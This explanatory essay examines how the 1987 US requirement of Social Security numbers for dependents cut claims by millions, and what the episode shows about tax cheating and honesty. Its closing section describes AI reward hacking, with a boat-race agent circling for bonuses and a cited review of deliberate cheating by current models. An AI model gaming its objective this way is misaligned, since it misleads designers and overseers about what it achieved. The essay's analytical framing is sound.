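# The seven million dependents who vanished from 1987 US tax returns

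## What did the Social Security number rule change, and what happened next?

Americans claimed about seven million fewer dependents on their 1987 income tax returns than on their 1986 returns. A dependent is someone, usually a child, whom a taxpayer supports and may list on a return to lower the tax owed. The 1987 return was the first on which taxpayers had to give a Social Security number, the federal government's ID number for an individual, for every dependent aged five or older.

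The Social Security number rule came from the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which rewrote the US income tax and also cut rates and raised some allowances. Economists and journalists have since cited the drop in dependents as a measure of earlier cheating, though researchers still disagree about how many of the missing claims were false. The dates are often confused because a "tax year" is the year in which people earn the income, and they file the return for it the following spring.

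### The exemption and who counted as a dependent

Claiming a dependent could lower a filer's tax because of the personal exemption, a fixed amount of income freed from tax for each person on the return. According to *The Value of Honesty*, a study of the episode by the economists LaLumia and Sallee (2011), the exemption rose from $1,080 in 1986 to $1,900 in 1987. The saving was the exemption multiplied by the tax rate on the filer's last dollar of income, so in 1987 a dependent saved $285 for a filer taxed at 15 percent and nothing for a filer who owed no tax.

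To claim a person as a dependent, a taxpayer had to satisfy five tests. The General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, set them out in GAO's *Erroneous Dependent and Filing Status Claims* (1993):

- The dependent's gross income cannot exceed the exemption amount, unless the dependent is the taxpayer's own child and is under 19, or under 24 and a full-time student.
- The dependent cannot file a joint return with a spouse, except to get back tax that an employer withheld.
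- The dependent must be a US citizen, or a resident of the United States, Canada or Mexico.
- The dependent must be related to the taxpayer or live in the taxpayer's household for the entire year.
- The taxpayer must provide more than half of the dependent's support.

The last of these is much harder than it looks, because the taxpayer has to add up housing, food, medical care, clothing and schooling, work out the dependent's share, and keep records that prove who paid. Without adequate records, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could disallow the exemption even if the taxpayer had paid more than half. A false claim could therefore involve a real child, not only an invented one. Both parents might list the same child, or an uncle might claim a nephew whose mother had paid slightly more than he had, and either could be an honest mistake.

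Until 1991, GAO notes, the five tests for the dependent exemption also determined whether a low-paid worker had a qualifying child for the Earned Income Credit, a separate tax credit for working families.

Before the 1987 form, none of this faced much checking. A filer wrote down the first names of the children and that was all. The IRS had no easy way to find out whether "Michael" existed, or whether Michael also appeared on his father's return in another state. It could find out by auditing, but it audited only about 1 percent of individual returns. (LaLumia and Sallee cite figures showing the rate sliding from 1.88 percent in 1977 to 1 percent in 1986.)

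### Where the idea came from

Popular accounts credit the rule to one man, an IRS researcher named John Szilagyi. In a typical version, *The Day Four Million Children Disappeared*, the political scientist Brian Klaas (2023) writes that Szilagyi was reading through returns in the mid-1980s when he noticed some odd names. One taxpayer had a dependent called Fluffy. Szilagyi began to wonder how many other dependents were fictional and proposed asking for Social Security numbers. Some colleagues objected strongly that collecting such data drifted towards the surveillance state of George Orwell's *1984*, but he eventually prevailed.

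That is a retelling from decades later, and Fluffy is an anecdote about one return. Reporting from the time supports the outline but gives the main role to the IRS rather than to one person. In August 1986, with the bill close to passage, the Los Angeles Times' *Children Must Have Social ID Under Tax Bill* reported that Congress had inserted the provision at the request of the IRS, which put false claims at 8.3 million children a year. The IRS said that some of those children did not exist, others had grown up and were working, and some had divorced parents who both claimed them. Pets had already come up too, when an accountant who would not give his name pointed out that dogs don't have Social Security numbers.

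The argument for the rule was financial. The bill was about to raise the exemption by three quarters, which would make false claims more tempting, and the IRS estimated that losses from illegal exemptions could reach $5.6 billion by 1990 if the form didn't change. That forecast looks high, because even a filer in the 28 percent bracket would save only $560 from a $2,000 exemption. Losing $5.6 billion on exemptions alone would therefore take ten million false claims, well above the 8.3 million that the IRS was then reporting. Presumably the agency expected cheating to spread, or included other tax benefits of claiming a dependent.

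Congress seems to have been at least as concerned about dependents being claimed twice as about children who didn't exist. The IRS, citing a Senate floor debate of June 1986, later described the number requirement as a way to ensure that the same dependent did not appear on more than one return.

### The provision and the new form

President Reagan signed the Act on 22 October 1986, according to the Social Security Administration's *Tax Reform Act of 1986*. Section 1524 of the Act added subsection (e) to section 6109 of the tax code. Judging by the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Identifying numbers* (2014), taxpayers who claimed an exemption for a dependent who had turned five before the end of the tax year had to include the dependent's identifying number on the return. Section 1524 also amended section 6676, which dealt with penalties for failing to supply such numbers.

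The definition of a dependent stayed the same. LaLumia and Sallee compared the two forms and found that none of the five tests had changed between them:

| | Form for 1986 | Form for 1987 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of each dependent child | First name only | Full name |
| Social Security number | Not required | Required from age five |
| Exemption per dependent | $1,080 | $1,900 |

The Act did change a related rule by allowing only one exemption per person from 1987. Through 1986, a working teenager could take a personal exemption on his own return while his parents also claimed him as a dependent.

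With a Social Security number, the IRS could confirm that a dependent existed and compare returns by computer to see whether anyone else had claimed the same person. In the early years, though, it ran that comparison for only a few percent of dependents.

A House staff member told the Los Angeles Times that Congress set the cut-off at age five because most people would apply for numbers in person, and it wanted to spare mothers a trip to the Social Security office with a baby or toddler. Congress applied the rule only to returns due after 31 December 1987 so that the Social Security Administration could prepare for the applications. The agency normally issued about 6 million new cards a year and expected 9 million extra applications by 15 April 1988, while its staff was shrinking. It called the effort "TINs for tots", after the taxpayer identification number. Parents had to produce two original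 documents showing each child's age and identity. Accepted documents included a birth certificate and a Girl Scouts membership card.

*Social Security Numbers Issued* (Long 1993), a review for the Social Security Administration's bulletin, reports that the agency issued 5.7 million new numbers in 1986 and 11.6 million in 1987, the highest total up to then. An amnesty for undocumented immigrants accounts for some of the rise, mostly among people over 16. But numbers issued to children aged five to nine, the youngest group the rule covered, rose from about 700,000 to almost 3.2 million in one year. Over 1987 and 1988, children under 16 received about 9.8 million more numbers than they would have at the 1986 rate, close to what the agency had predicted.

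### Seven million fewer claims

Taxpayers listed 77 million dependents for 1986 and 70 million for 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The IRS' Case of Missing Children*, and the drop brought the Treasury an extra $2.8 billion in tax. Szilagyi described the result in a 1990 IRS research report. LaLumia and Sallee cite his estimate of the drop as around 7 million dependents, or 9 percent of the total.

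A rough check supports the revenue figure. Spread over seven million dependents, $2.8 billion is $400 each, or 21 percent of a $1,900 exemption. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 99-514* (1986) set rates for 1987 that ranged from 11 to 38.5 percent. A married couple paid 15 percent on taxable income between $3,000 and $28,000, then 28 percent up to $45,000. One exemption saved $285 in the 15 percent bracket and $532 in the 28 percent bracket. If every missing dependent belonged to one of those two brackets, a $400 average would mean that a little under half were in the higher one.

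That figure may be slightly high, but a second calculation gives a similar one. LaLumia and Sallee used the returns of filers who lost a dependent in 1987 to calculate that one dependent had saved them an average of $254 under the 1986 rules. That is 23.5 percent of the old $1,080 exemption. The Act lowered rates for most taxpayers between the two years, so 21 percent for 1987 is about what one would expect.

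The $2.8 billion doesn't measure how much of the drop came from people who stopped cheating, though. Parents who left an eligible child off the 1987 return, because the child had no number or because they were confused, paid the extra tax just as people who stopped claiming false dependents did.

### The wrong spring

Much of the episode's fame comes from *Freakonomics*, the 2005 bestseller by the economist Steven Levitt and the journalist Stephen Dubner. Snopes' *Declaration of Non Dependents* quotes its account, in which seven million children disappear "one spring evening at midnight in 1987". Klaas also dates the disappearance to April 1987 but puts the number of children at four million, presumably based on LaLumia and Sallee's later estimate of 4.2 million. Levitt kept telling the story on stage. Accounting Today's *Claiming Pets as Dependents* reports a version from one of his keynote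 talks and explains the missing dependents as pets and imaginary children.

The rule first applied to returns for tax year 1987, which people filed in early 1988. Returns due in spring 1987 covered 1986 income and used the old form, on which filers listed dependents by first name only. Dating the drop to spring 1987 therefore puts it a year too early. The mistake probably comes from reading "1987" as the filing season, when in the statistics it refers to the tax year.

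This small dating error affects how to interpret the drop. Snopes suggests that many parents may have sat down to do their returns in 1987 and realised too late that their children had no numbers. In fact, those parents had almost eighteen months between the signing of the Act and the April 1988 filing deadline. Some will still have missed the news, but last-minute surprise is a weaker explanation than the popular chronology makes it seem.

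### How the rule grew

Congress lowered the age limit three times in the next eight years:

| First tax year | Dependents who needed a number | Law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1987 | Aged five or older | Tax Reform Act of 1986 |
| 1989 | Aged two or older | Family Support Act of 1988 |
| 1991 | Aged one or older | Public Law 101-508 (1990) |
| 1995 | All | Public Law 103-465 (1994) |

According to LaLumia and Sallee, the gradual steps were meant to give families time to obtain numbers. The first step still surprised some people. The Los Angeles Times' *Exempting Children by the Numbers* describes a father from Burbank who was at a Social Security office a few days before the April 1990 deadline and had not known that the law now covered two-year-olds. Double claims were again the reason for the extension. An official reply to a citizen who objected to the requirement, published by Tax Notes,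 says Congress had been worried about cases such as divorced parents who both continued to claim their children.

Getting a Social Security number for a baby became much easier over the same period. In 1987 the Social Security Administration began a pilot in three states that let parents request a number while registering a birth. Long reports that 45 states had joined by the end of 1991. By 1995 Congress could require a number for dependents of any age, with a short grace period for babies born in the last weeks of 1995 and 1996.

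The Small Business Job Protection Act of 1996 then changed the consequence of leaving the number out. Congress repealed subsection (e), which had required taxpayers to supply the number, and added a new rule, section 151(e), to the provisions that grant the exemption. The IRS reads the new rule as denying the exemption for any dependent without a valid number on the return, even if the child is real and passes all five tests.

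Congress has since cut the exemption to zero, starting with tax year 2018, and much of the tax relief for dependents now comes through credits. The IRS still requires identifying numbers for dependents claimed for these credits. One of the credits covers dependents who do not qualify for the main child credit. As of October 2024, the IRS had denied it to nearly 390,000 taxpayers on returns for 2018 to 2023 because the dependents had no identifying number (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2024).

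## How many of the seven million were false claims?

About four million of the vanished dependents were probably false claims. LaLumia and Sallee reached that estimate by following individual taxpayers before and after the 1987 change. It covers false claims of every kind, and nobody has a good count of the invented dependents alone. The total drop was probably closer to five million than seven.

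### Seven million or five million?

The Los Angeles Times reported a fall from 77 million to 70 million, which agrees with Szilagyi's estimate. *Individual Income Tax Returns, Preliminary Data, 1987*, by the IRS statisticians Hostetter and Bates, gives the same 77 million for 1986 but 72 million for 1987. The Congressional Research Service has put the drop at 7.5 million, and one account describes the seven million as a shortfall against an IRS projection.

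The final figures make it unlikely that a later revision of the preliminary data explains the difference. According to the IRS's *Individual Income Tax Returns 1987* (1990), Americans filed 103.0 million returns for 1986 and 107.0 million for 1987. LaLumia and Sallee report that the number of dependents per return fell from 0.75 to 0.67, which implies about 77 million dependents for 1986 and 72 million for 1987. Seventy million dependents in 1987 would have been 0.65 per return.

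The seven million figure may be the shortfall from the IRS's projection. If the IRS had expected the count to grow by a million or two, a fall of five million would have left it six or seven million short. LaLumia and Sallee describe Szilagyi's figure as the amount by which the reform lowered the number of dependents, which could mean either the actual fall or the shortfall from the projection.

Dependents per return is a poor measure of the drop on its own, because the number of returns grew for an unrelated reason. The 1986 Act required many more dependents to file their own returns, such as teenagers with a little interest income. Weber's *Individual Income Tax Returns for 1987* attributes much of an 8 percent rise in filings of the 1040EZ, the simplest form, to these dependents. Even if taxpayers had claimed 77 million dependents again for 1987, the ratio would have fallen to 0.72, so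 about a third of its fall came from the growth in returns.

Total exemptions are an even worse guide to the number of false claims. They fell by 28 million, but 17.7 million of those were extra exemptions for age and blindness, which Congress had replaced with a larger standard deduction.

### The families who lost seven or more

According to Snopes, Szilagyi found that more than 11,000 families claimed at least seven fewer dependents for 1987 than for 1986, and that in more than 1,000 audits the IRS disallowed the dependents in question.

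It is hard to think of an innocent way to lose seven dependents in a year, so these cases are good evidence that some taxpayers were inventing children on a large scale. But eleven thousand families with seven missing dependents each account for only 77,000, about 1 percent of the seven million. Even at ten each, they would account for under 2 percent. The typical missing dependent came from a household that dropped one or two, and an audit of the extreme cases can't establish whether those households' claims were false.

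### Counting the extra losses

LaLumia and Sallee used a panel of tax returns, which follows the same taxpayers from year to year, rather than audits. The University of Michigan had compiled the panel from IRS samples, selecting people by the last four digits of their Social Security numbers, which is nearly random.

The panel, which covers 1979 to 1990, includes 9,099 filers who appear for both 1986 and 1987. Of these, 3,551 claimed at least one dependent for 1986. Some would have lost a dependent anyway, because children grow up and parents divorce and agree that the other parent will claim the child. But 721 of the 3,551 filers, or 20.3 percent, lost at least one dependent in 1987, compared with an average of 14.0 percent in the panel's other years.

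At the usual rate, about 497 of the 9,099 filers would have lost a dependent, but 721 did. The excess of 224 is 31 percent of those who lost a dependent and about 2.5 percent of all the filers. LaLumia and Sallee assume that all 224 had been making false claims and stopped because of the new form. Scaled up to the whole country, the extra losses come to 4.2 million dependents, or 5.5 percent of all those claimed for 1986.

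The scaling looks about right. Two and a half percent of 103 million returns is roughly 2.5 million filers, so each would have dropped about 1.7 dependents. That average is plausible because 4.4 percent of filers with dependents lost more than one in 1987, compared with 2.2 to 2.9 percent in other years.

Still, this national estimate is based on 224 people. If we treat the panel as a simple random sample and the 14.0 percent as exact, the usual 95 percent confidence interval is about 3.3 million to 5.1 million. Seven million is well outside that range, and a fall of five million is just inside it.

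The method also counts only false claims that stopped in 1987. Someone who invented a son in 1984 and kept claiming him in 1987, using a made-up or borrowed Social Security number, isn't counted. The total number of false claims on 1986 returns must therefore have been higher than 4.2 million.

### Could the missing dependents have been legitimate?

A fall in the number of children can't explain the drop. LaLumia and Sallee compared the number of child dependents with Census estimates of the population under 19 and under 24. The ratio of dependents to each population was fairly steady until 1987 and then fell sharply, with no matching change in the population.

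The most obvious innocent explanation is that parents left out real children who had no Social Security number. The Social Security Administration issued 11.6 million new numbers in 1987, a jump that shows many children had lacked one but also suggests that parents who stood to lose an exemption got the number. It issued another 11.4 million in 1988. Children under five, who were the most likely to lack a number, didn't need one yet.

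A better test is whether the missing dependents came back. Parents who missed the deadline in 1988 would have had a number by 1989 and could have claimed the child again. LaLumia and Sallee checked how many of the 721 filers who lost a dependent in 1987 gained one in later years. These filers were no more likely to gain one than people who had lost a dependent in an ordinary year, and immediately afterwards they were, if anything, slightly less likely. Dependents per return did not rebound nationally either, staying between 0.66 and 0.69 for the next ten years.

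This is strong evidence against the explanation that taxpayers were only temporarily short of Social Security numbers. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that some stopped claiming eligible dependents for good. The rules allowed taxpayers to claim certain relatives living in Mexico or Canada, for example, and some may have been unable to get numbers for them. Others may have supported a nephew for years without keeping receipts, and stopped claiming him when the form became stricter. LaLumia and Sallee don't estimate how many such cases there were. I expect there were few, though no one appears to have checked.

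Working teenagers and students may also account for some of the missing dependents. The Act ended their double exemption, and if many families had let the child take the single one that remained, the number of dependents would have fallen without anyone having cheated. But the exemption was worth more to whoever paid the higher tax rate, which was nearly always the parent. Using survey data from March 1987 on 11,369 people aged 15 to 23 who lived with a parent, counting those over 18 only if they were full-time students, LaLumia and Sallee found that just 2 percent had an income as high as their parents', and that the median income was 1.5 percent of the parents'. Some families will have let the child take the exemption anyway, but a great many would have had to do so to produce millions of missing dependents.

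Hostetter and Bates mention another change for older children, a $1,900 income limit for dependents who were neither under 19 nor full-time students. This can't have caused the drop either, because the income test already existed and its limit rose with the exemption, which made slightly more people eligible.

The rise in the income threshold for filing a return mattered a little. For a married couple under 65, it went from $5,830 to $7,560, so some poor families could stop filing, and their children would no longer appear in the statistics. When LaLumia and Sallee left out everyone below the 1987 threshold, their estimate fell from 4.2 million to 3.8 million. That correction may be too large, because the Earned Income Credit became more generous the same year and gave low-paid parents a new reason to file. According to Hostetter and Bates, the number of returns claiming the credit rose from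 6.3 million to 8.8 million.

### Invented, duplicate or ineligible?

None of this distinguishes invented dependents from other kinds of false claim. In the panel, a divorced father who stopped listing a daughter whom her mother also listed looks the same as a taxpayer who stopped listing a pet.

The IRS's pre-reform estimate of 8.3 million false claims a year also counted invented, duplicate and ineligible dependents together. The press described the 8.3 million as non-existent children. Later retellings treated the seven million missing dependents the same way. Christianity Today, following Levitt, wrote that all of them had existed only as "phantom exemptions".

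The 8.3 million would be about 11 percent of the dependents claimed for 1986. That is very close to the error rate in the IRS's random audits for 1979, so the agency presumably derived its estimate from audits of this kind. If so, the estimate included exemptions that auditors disallowed for any reason, including poor record-keeping.

### The audits that found no improvement

Those random audits are the biggest problem for the usual story. Every three or four years, under its Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program, the IRS audited every line of a random sample of returns, so the results did not depend on whom the agency suspected. Auditors found that 4.3 percent of dependent exemptions were erroneous for 1965 and 11.2 percent for 1979, according to figures LaLumia and Sallee take from Szilagyi.

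The rate of erroneous claims was not much lower for 1988, although it should have been if millions of false claims disappeared in 1987. GAO reports that the 1988 audits implied 9 million erroneous dependents, which reduced taxable income by $17 billion. Those 9 million were roughly 12 to 13 percent of the dependents claimed.

Szilagyi concluded that the new rule reversed a 20-year rise in erroneous claims. By Snopes' account, he thought 4 to 5 million illegal claims remained, about half of what the 1988 audits implied. He probably didn't have those audits, because he published in August 1990, little more than a year after people filed their 1988 returns, and auditing some 54,000 returns takes time. He presumably inferred the reversal from the fall in the number of claims.

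How far false claims fell depends on how common they were just before the reform. The error rate rose by about half a percentage point a year between 1965 and 1979. At that pace it would have reached nearly 15 percent by 1986, or some 11 million dependents. Subtracting Szilagyi's seven million leaves about four million, close to his own figure for what remained, while subtracting LaLumia and Sallee's 4.2 million leaves about seven million. The 9 million for 1988 would then be an improvement, though a smaller one than either estimate predicts. But if the rate had levelled off at around 11 percent, as the IRS's 8.3 million implies, there was no improvement.

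What the auditors were counting matters too. GAO went through 554 of the audited returns on which the IRS had disallowed a dependent, enough to represent 6.1 million of the 9 million errors:

| Why the IRS disallowed the dependent | Dependents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taxpayer did not provide more than half of the support | 2.6 million | 42% |
| Taxpayer lacked records to prove the support | 1.9 million | 31% |
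| Dependent failed another test | 1.6 million | 27% |

The support test accounts for 73 percent of the errors, and in 43 percent of those cases the problem was missing records. Some of these taxpayers may have been entitled to the exemption all along. GAO also estimated that 3.5 million of the 6.1 million dependents would have qualified under a simpler rule requiring them to live with the taxpayer for more than six months. These were real people with genuine Social Security numbers, so asking for the numbers would not have exposed the claims as false.

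GAO left 85 returns out of this breakdown because the taxpayer had never answered the audit notice and the IRS had disallowed the exemptions by default. These represent about 1.1 million returns nationally. If they averaged 1.5 dependents each, like the rest of the sample, they claimed perhaps 1.7 million dependents. Some of these taxpayers had probably moved or panicked, but anyone who had invented a child had a strong reason not to answer, so the breakdown probably understates how many dependents were invented.

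The new form had not eliminated the errors it was supposed to catch, either. GAO estimated that a full computer match would have found 2.4 million of the 6.1 million, either because someone else had claimed the same dependent or because the dependent earned too much. For 1988 the IRS matched only about 3 percent of dependents' numbers. People also continued to claim absent children. LaLumia and Sallee cite an estimate by the economist Jeffrey Liebman that 11 to 13 percent of people who received the Earned Income Credit for 1990 had no child in their household the following March.

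The most likely explanation is that the panel and the audits mostly measured different things. The rule deterred people from making claims that a number would expose, while most of the errors that auditors found in 1988 involved real dependents and disputed support. The audits may also have caught errors that would have been missed in 1979, because auditors could now use each dependent's number to check whether another taxpayer had listed the same child.

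This doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because many dependents in the earlier audits must also have failed the support test. If those failures were just as common before the reform, removing four million other false claims should still have lowered the overall rate. A breakdown of the pre-1987 audits by which test each dependent failed would largely settle the matter, but GAO analysed only the returns for 1988.

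## Why did some people cheat, why did most not, and why did the cheating stop?

Judged only by money and risk, claiming a false dependent made sense for almost everyone who owed income tax for 1986. About 97.5 percent of filers did not do it, probably in large part because they were unwilling to lie. Those who had cheated probably stopped because they expected the IRS to check the new numbers, although it checked very few.

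### What a false dependent was worth

The standard economic model of tax evasion comes from a 1972 paper by Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo. It treats evasion as a gamble in which the taxpayer keeps the money if nobody checks and repays it with a penalty if somebody does. It assumes that lying itself doesn't bother the taxpayer. In the original version, the taxpayer chooses how much income to hide. LaLumia and Sallee adapted the model to a yes-or-no decision about claiming one extra dependent.

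Suppose the false dependent saves an amount S in tax, the chance of detection is p, and the penalty is a fraction f of the tax evaded. For a risk-neutral filer, meaning one who cares only about the average outcome, cheating is worth

S × (1 − p) − f × S × p = S × (1 − p − fp)

In LaLumia and Sallee's base case, cheating saves $275 in tax, the chance of detection is 2 percent and the penalty is 20 percent of that saving. The expected value of cheating is then 275 × (1 − 0.02 − 0.004), or about $268. Cheating stops being worthwhile only when the chance of detection reaches 1/(1 + 0.2), or about 83 percent.

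The assumed 2 percent chance of being caught is high, since the IRS audited only about 1 percent of returns by 1986. The 20 percent penalty may be too lenient, because it applies to negligence, and inventing a child is usually deliberate. The penalty for fraud is 75 percent, but using it lowers the value of cheating only to $265 and the break-even chance of being caught to 57 percent. Disliking risk also makes little difference, because $275 was small next to an average after-tax income of $21,670. The formula leaves out criminal prosecution, which some filers may have feared more than any penalty.

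The same puzzle exists for tax evasion in general. *Why do people pay taxes?* (2007) gives realistic audit rates of 1 to 3 percent and penalties of half to twice the tax evaded. Even at the top of both ranges, a taxpayer would keep, on average, 91 cents of each dollar of tax evaded.

LaLumia and Sallee solve this by adding a personal cost of lying, measured in dollars. It is the amount a filer would give up to avoid lying, whether or not anyone found out, so it doesn't include the shame of exposure. In the base case, a filer cheats only if this cost is below $268.

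### Why so few people took the money

The 97.5 percent figure excludes the 2.5 percent of filers who, by LaLumia and Sallee's estimate, stopped making false claims in 1987. It is a little too high because the estimate leaves out anyone who kept cheating. Still, the 9 million erroneous dependents implied by the 1988 audits would be spread over about 6 million returns, at 1.5 per return. Those returns make up less than 6 percent of the total, and many of the errors were honest.

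Filers who lost no dependent in 1987 could have saved an average of $275 each (about $550 in 2010 dollars), or 7 percent of their tax bill, by claiming a false dependent earlier. But 7.3 percent of them would have saved nothing, because they owed too little tax for another exemption to matter. Excluding this group raises the estimated share of cheaters only from about 2.5 to 2.7 percent.

A more serious objection is that many people never thought of claiming a false dependent. LaLumia and Sallee reply that the dependents box was near the top of the form and that most taxpayers had used it. Sixty-six percent of filers who appear in every year of their panel claimed a dependent at some point. They add that someone with no scruples would have looked for easy ways to cheat, so failing to notice this one is itself a sign of honesty.

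That last argument is weaker than it sounds. A person who never considered inventing a child hasn't turned down $275 to stay honest, and might have invented one if a friend had suggested it. Looking only at filers who claimed a dependent avoids most of this problem, because they knew how the box worked. About 6 percent of those who claimed one for 1986 appear to have been cheating, and the other 94 percent apparently used the box properly.

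Fear of an audit could also have kept people honest, if they greatly overestimated the risk. In a 1987 survey about their 1986 returns, 35 percent of taxpayers thought an audit was not very likely, 42 percent thought it was highly unlikely and 15 percent weren't sure. Those answers are about audits in general, and someone who had falsely claimed a dependent might have felt more exposed. But the extra claim would hardly have raised the risk. About 39 percent of filers in the panel claimed a dependent, so even if the IRS had audited only those filers, an overall audit rate of 2 percent would have meant a rate of 5 percent for them.

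However, people may not calculate the risk at all. For *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues (2017) worked with Uruguay's tax authority to send letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms. Adding statistics on audits and penalties to a standard letter raised the firms' tax payments by about 7 percent over the following year. Yet a later survey found that the statistics had lowered the firms' estimates of their chance of an audit. Firms told of a higher chance also paid no more than firms told of a lower one. Bergolo and colleagues conclude that mentioning audits frightened people without making them weigh the odds.

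If American filers felt the same way, some of what LaLumia and Sallee count as honesty was fear. A later field experiment on payroll tax in Bulgaria gives this idea less support. Doerrenberg, Pfrang and Schmitz (2024) found that neglect of the odds of an audit played only a minor role. Moral appeals also raised payments, but the increase from warnings of a likely audit was 50 percent larger.

Fear of being caught can't fully explain why most people didn't cheat. LaLumia and Sallee cite laboratory experiments in which some people paid the tax they owed even though they knew nobody would audit them.

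### Who the likely cheaters were

Researchers can't identify individual cheaters in the panel, but they can estimate what cheaters were like as a group. LaLumia and Sallee assumed that people who lost a dependent in 1986 were honest, since nothing had yet happened to make a cheater stop. They compared this group with people who lost one in 1987, an estimated 31 percent of whom were cheaters. Any difference between the groups must come from that 31 percent, so dividing the difference by 0.31 gives the difference between cheaters and honest filers.

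For example, 23.3 percent of the 1986 group had filed as head of household the year before, compared with 31.1 percent of the 1987 group. Head of household is a filing status with lower tax rates, for unmarried people who keep a home for a child or other dependent. The gap of 7.8 points, divided by 0.31, becomes 25 points:

| | Lost a dependent in 1986 | Lost a dependent in 1987 | Implied for cheaters |
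| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head of household | 23% | 31% | 48% |
| Married, filing jointly | 70% | 62% | 45% |
| Claimed the child care credit | 8% | 13% | 24% |

A second method, which compares people who gained dependents with people who lost them, gives differences in the same directions. The evidence on other traits is less certain. By both methods, cheaters were less likely to contribute to the presidential election campaign fund, which would fit a weak sense of civic duty. But when LaLumia and Sallee compared people who lost a dependent for the first time in 1987 with people who had also lost one before, the likely cheaters contributed more often.

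Cheaters don't seem to have had more money at stake than other filers. People who lost a dependent in 1987 had saved an average of $254 in tax by claiming the last one, the same as people who lost one in 1986. Filers who kept all their dependents would have paid $276 more in tax if they had claimed one fewer.

LaLumia and Sallee infer that people differ a great deal in how much money it would take for them to lie. If everyone were willing to lie for any amount over, say, $300, cheaters would have saved clearly more by cheating than honest filers could have. They didn't, so something other than money must have separated the two groups. LaLumia and Sallee also cite an estimate by the economist Janet McCubbin that an extra $100 of Earned Income Credit raised the chance of wrongly claiming a child only from 8 to 8.4 percent.

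The inference is reasonable, but it has weaknesses. Given the size of the groups and the spread of savings within them, the cheaters' average could plausibly have been about $45 higher or lower than the honest filers'. The $254 also covers only the effect of claiming one dependent. It excludes any false child care bill and may exclude the benefit of filing as head of household. The likely cheaters claimed both extras more often, so their total gain may well have been larger than average.

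The remaining difference may also reflect more than honesty. LaLumia and Sallee acknowledge that people may have differed in how likely they thought an audit was. They probably also differed in opportunity. A divorced father could list a real daughter who lived with her mother and half believe he was entitled to, while a married couple without children would have had to make somebody up. Heads of household may more often have had a real child they could plausibly claim.

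### Why claims stopped when the IRS checked so few numbers

According to GAO, the IRS compared only about 3 percent of dependents' numbers for 1988 with the numbers in other tax returns, income reports and the records of certain benefit programmes. Even in this limited check, staff sometimes mistyped numbers, which made it look as if two families had claimed the same child when they hadn't. When two taxpayers had claimed the same dependent, the IRS didn't always contact both. A made-up number that belonged to nobody might have matched nothing and gone undetected.

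Suppose nevertheless that every match caught a false claim, and that the chance of detection therefore rose from 2 to 5 percent. The same formula gives 275 × (1 − 0.05 − 0.01), or about $258. In the table, the values for 20, 40 and 60 percent are LaLumia and Sallee's, which allow for some dislike of risk:

| Chance of detection | Value of a false dependent |
| --- | --- |
| 2% | $268 |
| 5% | $258 |
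| 20% | $208 |
| 40% | $142 |
| 60% | $76 |
| 83% | $0 |

A $10 fall should have stopped only people who would lie for $268 but not for $258. Under the model, cheating should have risen in 1987, because the exemption had gone up. Among filers who had dependents and didn't go on to lose one, the average saving from an additional dependent rose from $243 under the 1986 rules to $349 under the 1987 rules. Even with a 5 percent chance of detection, the saving was worth $328 to a risk-neutral filer, up from $237 the year before. The actual risk therefore can't explain why claims for some four million dependents stopped.

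Klaas puts the chance of being caught claiming an invented child in 1987 at 3 percent, but filers had no way of knowing that. The form asked for a government number, and many presumably assumed that a computer would check it. To be deterred, they would have needed to overestimate the risk by a lot. With $275 at stake, someone whose cost of lying was $200 would stop if he thought the chance of being caught was above 23 percent, and someone whose cost was $100 would stop only if he thought it was above 53 percent.

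A false claim now also meant making up a nine-digit official number or borrowing another child's, which is deliberate and much harder to explain away than simply writing "Michael" on a form. That could have made people more reluctant to lie even if they didn't expect to be checked. It also made the 75 percent fraud penalty more likely, although even with that penalty, a false claim would still be worth about $251 at a 5 percent chance of detection.

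There is better evidence that perceived risk matters, though all of it comes from other settings. The closest case is an experiment in Finland, where the tax authority can use registers of who owns and who lives in each flat to find landlords who don't report rent. *Tax Compliance in the Rental Housing Market* (Eerola, Kosonen and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in May 2026) found that letters about the use of such data made people more likely to report rental income. According to an earlier version of the paper, simple instructions on how to file also increased reporting, so part of the effect may have come from reminding people of the rule.

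The idea that an invented number feels like a worse lie is plausible but hasn't been tested in a comparable way. LaLumia and Sallee note that reported charitable donations fell by 75 percent when France began to require receipts, which fits either explanation. Nobody seems to have asked the Americans who stopped cheating why they did, and the tax data can't separate filers who feared a computer would catch them from those who couldn't bring themselves to make up a number.

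### Unwilling or unable?

The best-known evidence against a large role for honesty comes from Denmark. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority chose half of them at random and audited them thoroughly. The study concluded that evasion was low mainly because employers, banks and others report so much income to the authorities that people can't hide it, and not because taxpayers are unwilling to cheat. American data fit this view. LaLumia and Sallee cite an estimate that self-employed people, whose income mostly isn't reported by anyone else, declare less than half of it.

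Before 1987, though, only taxpayers reported dependents to the IRS. Almost anyone could have added a false one, but few did, so being unable to cheat can't explain why most people didn't. It may help explain why the minority who had cheated stopped once they needed a Social Security number for a dependent.

A German church tax offers a test of whether people pay without enforcement. Protestants in one Bavarian church district owe between €5 and €100 a year, and the church doesn't pursue those who don't pay. According to J-PAL's *The Role of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance in Germany*, only 21 percent paid what they owed or more, and most of the rest paid nothing. Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues, who ran an experiment with the district, still call the voluntary compliance substantial and suggest that a sense of duty may account for a significant part of it (*Extrinsic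 and intrinsic motivations for tax compliance*, 2016).

Compliance with the church tax, at 21 percent, was far below the 97.5 percent for dependents. Confusion accounts for some of the non-payment, since a shorter and clearer letter raised payments by previous evaders by 43 percent. Many members may also have felt they owed the church little, as fewer than 9 percent attended services. Evading the church tax also only required ignoring a letter, just as a self-employed person could evade tax by leaving out some income, whereas an American who wanted a false exemption had to write down a dependent he knew he couldn't claim. People may be much more willing to omit information than to write down something false. If so, the 97.5 percent is a poor guide to how honest they are about the rest of the return.

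## How well does the episode work as an analogy for specification gaming in AI?

The episode is useful for understanding how to measure specification gaming but is a poor guide to its causes. Specification gaming, or reward hacking, means that an AI system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted. In one early case, a boat in a virtual race sped in circles collecting bonus items instead of finishing the course. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traces the problem from simple exploits like this one to deliberate cheating by current models.

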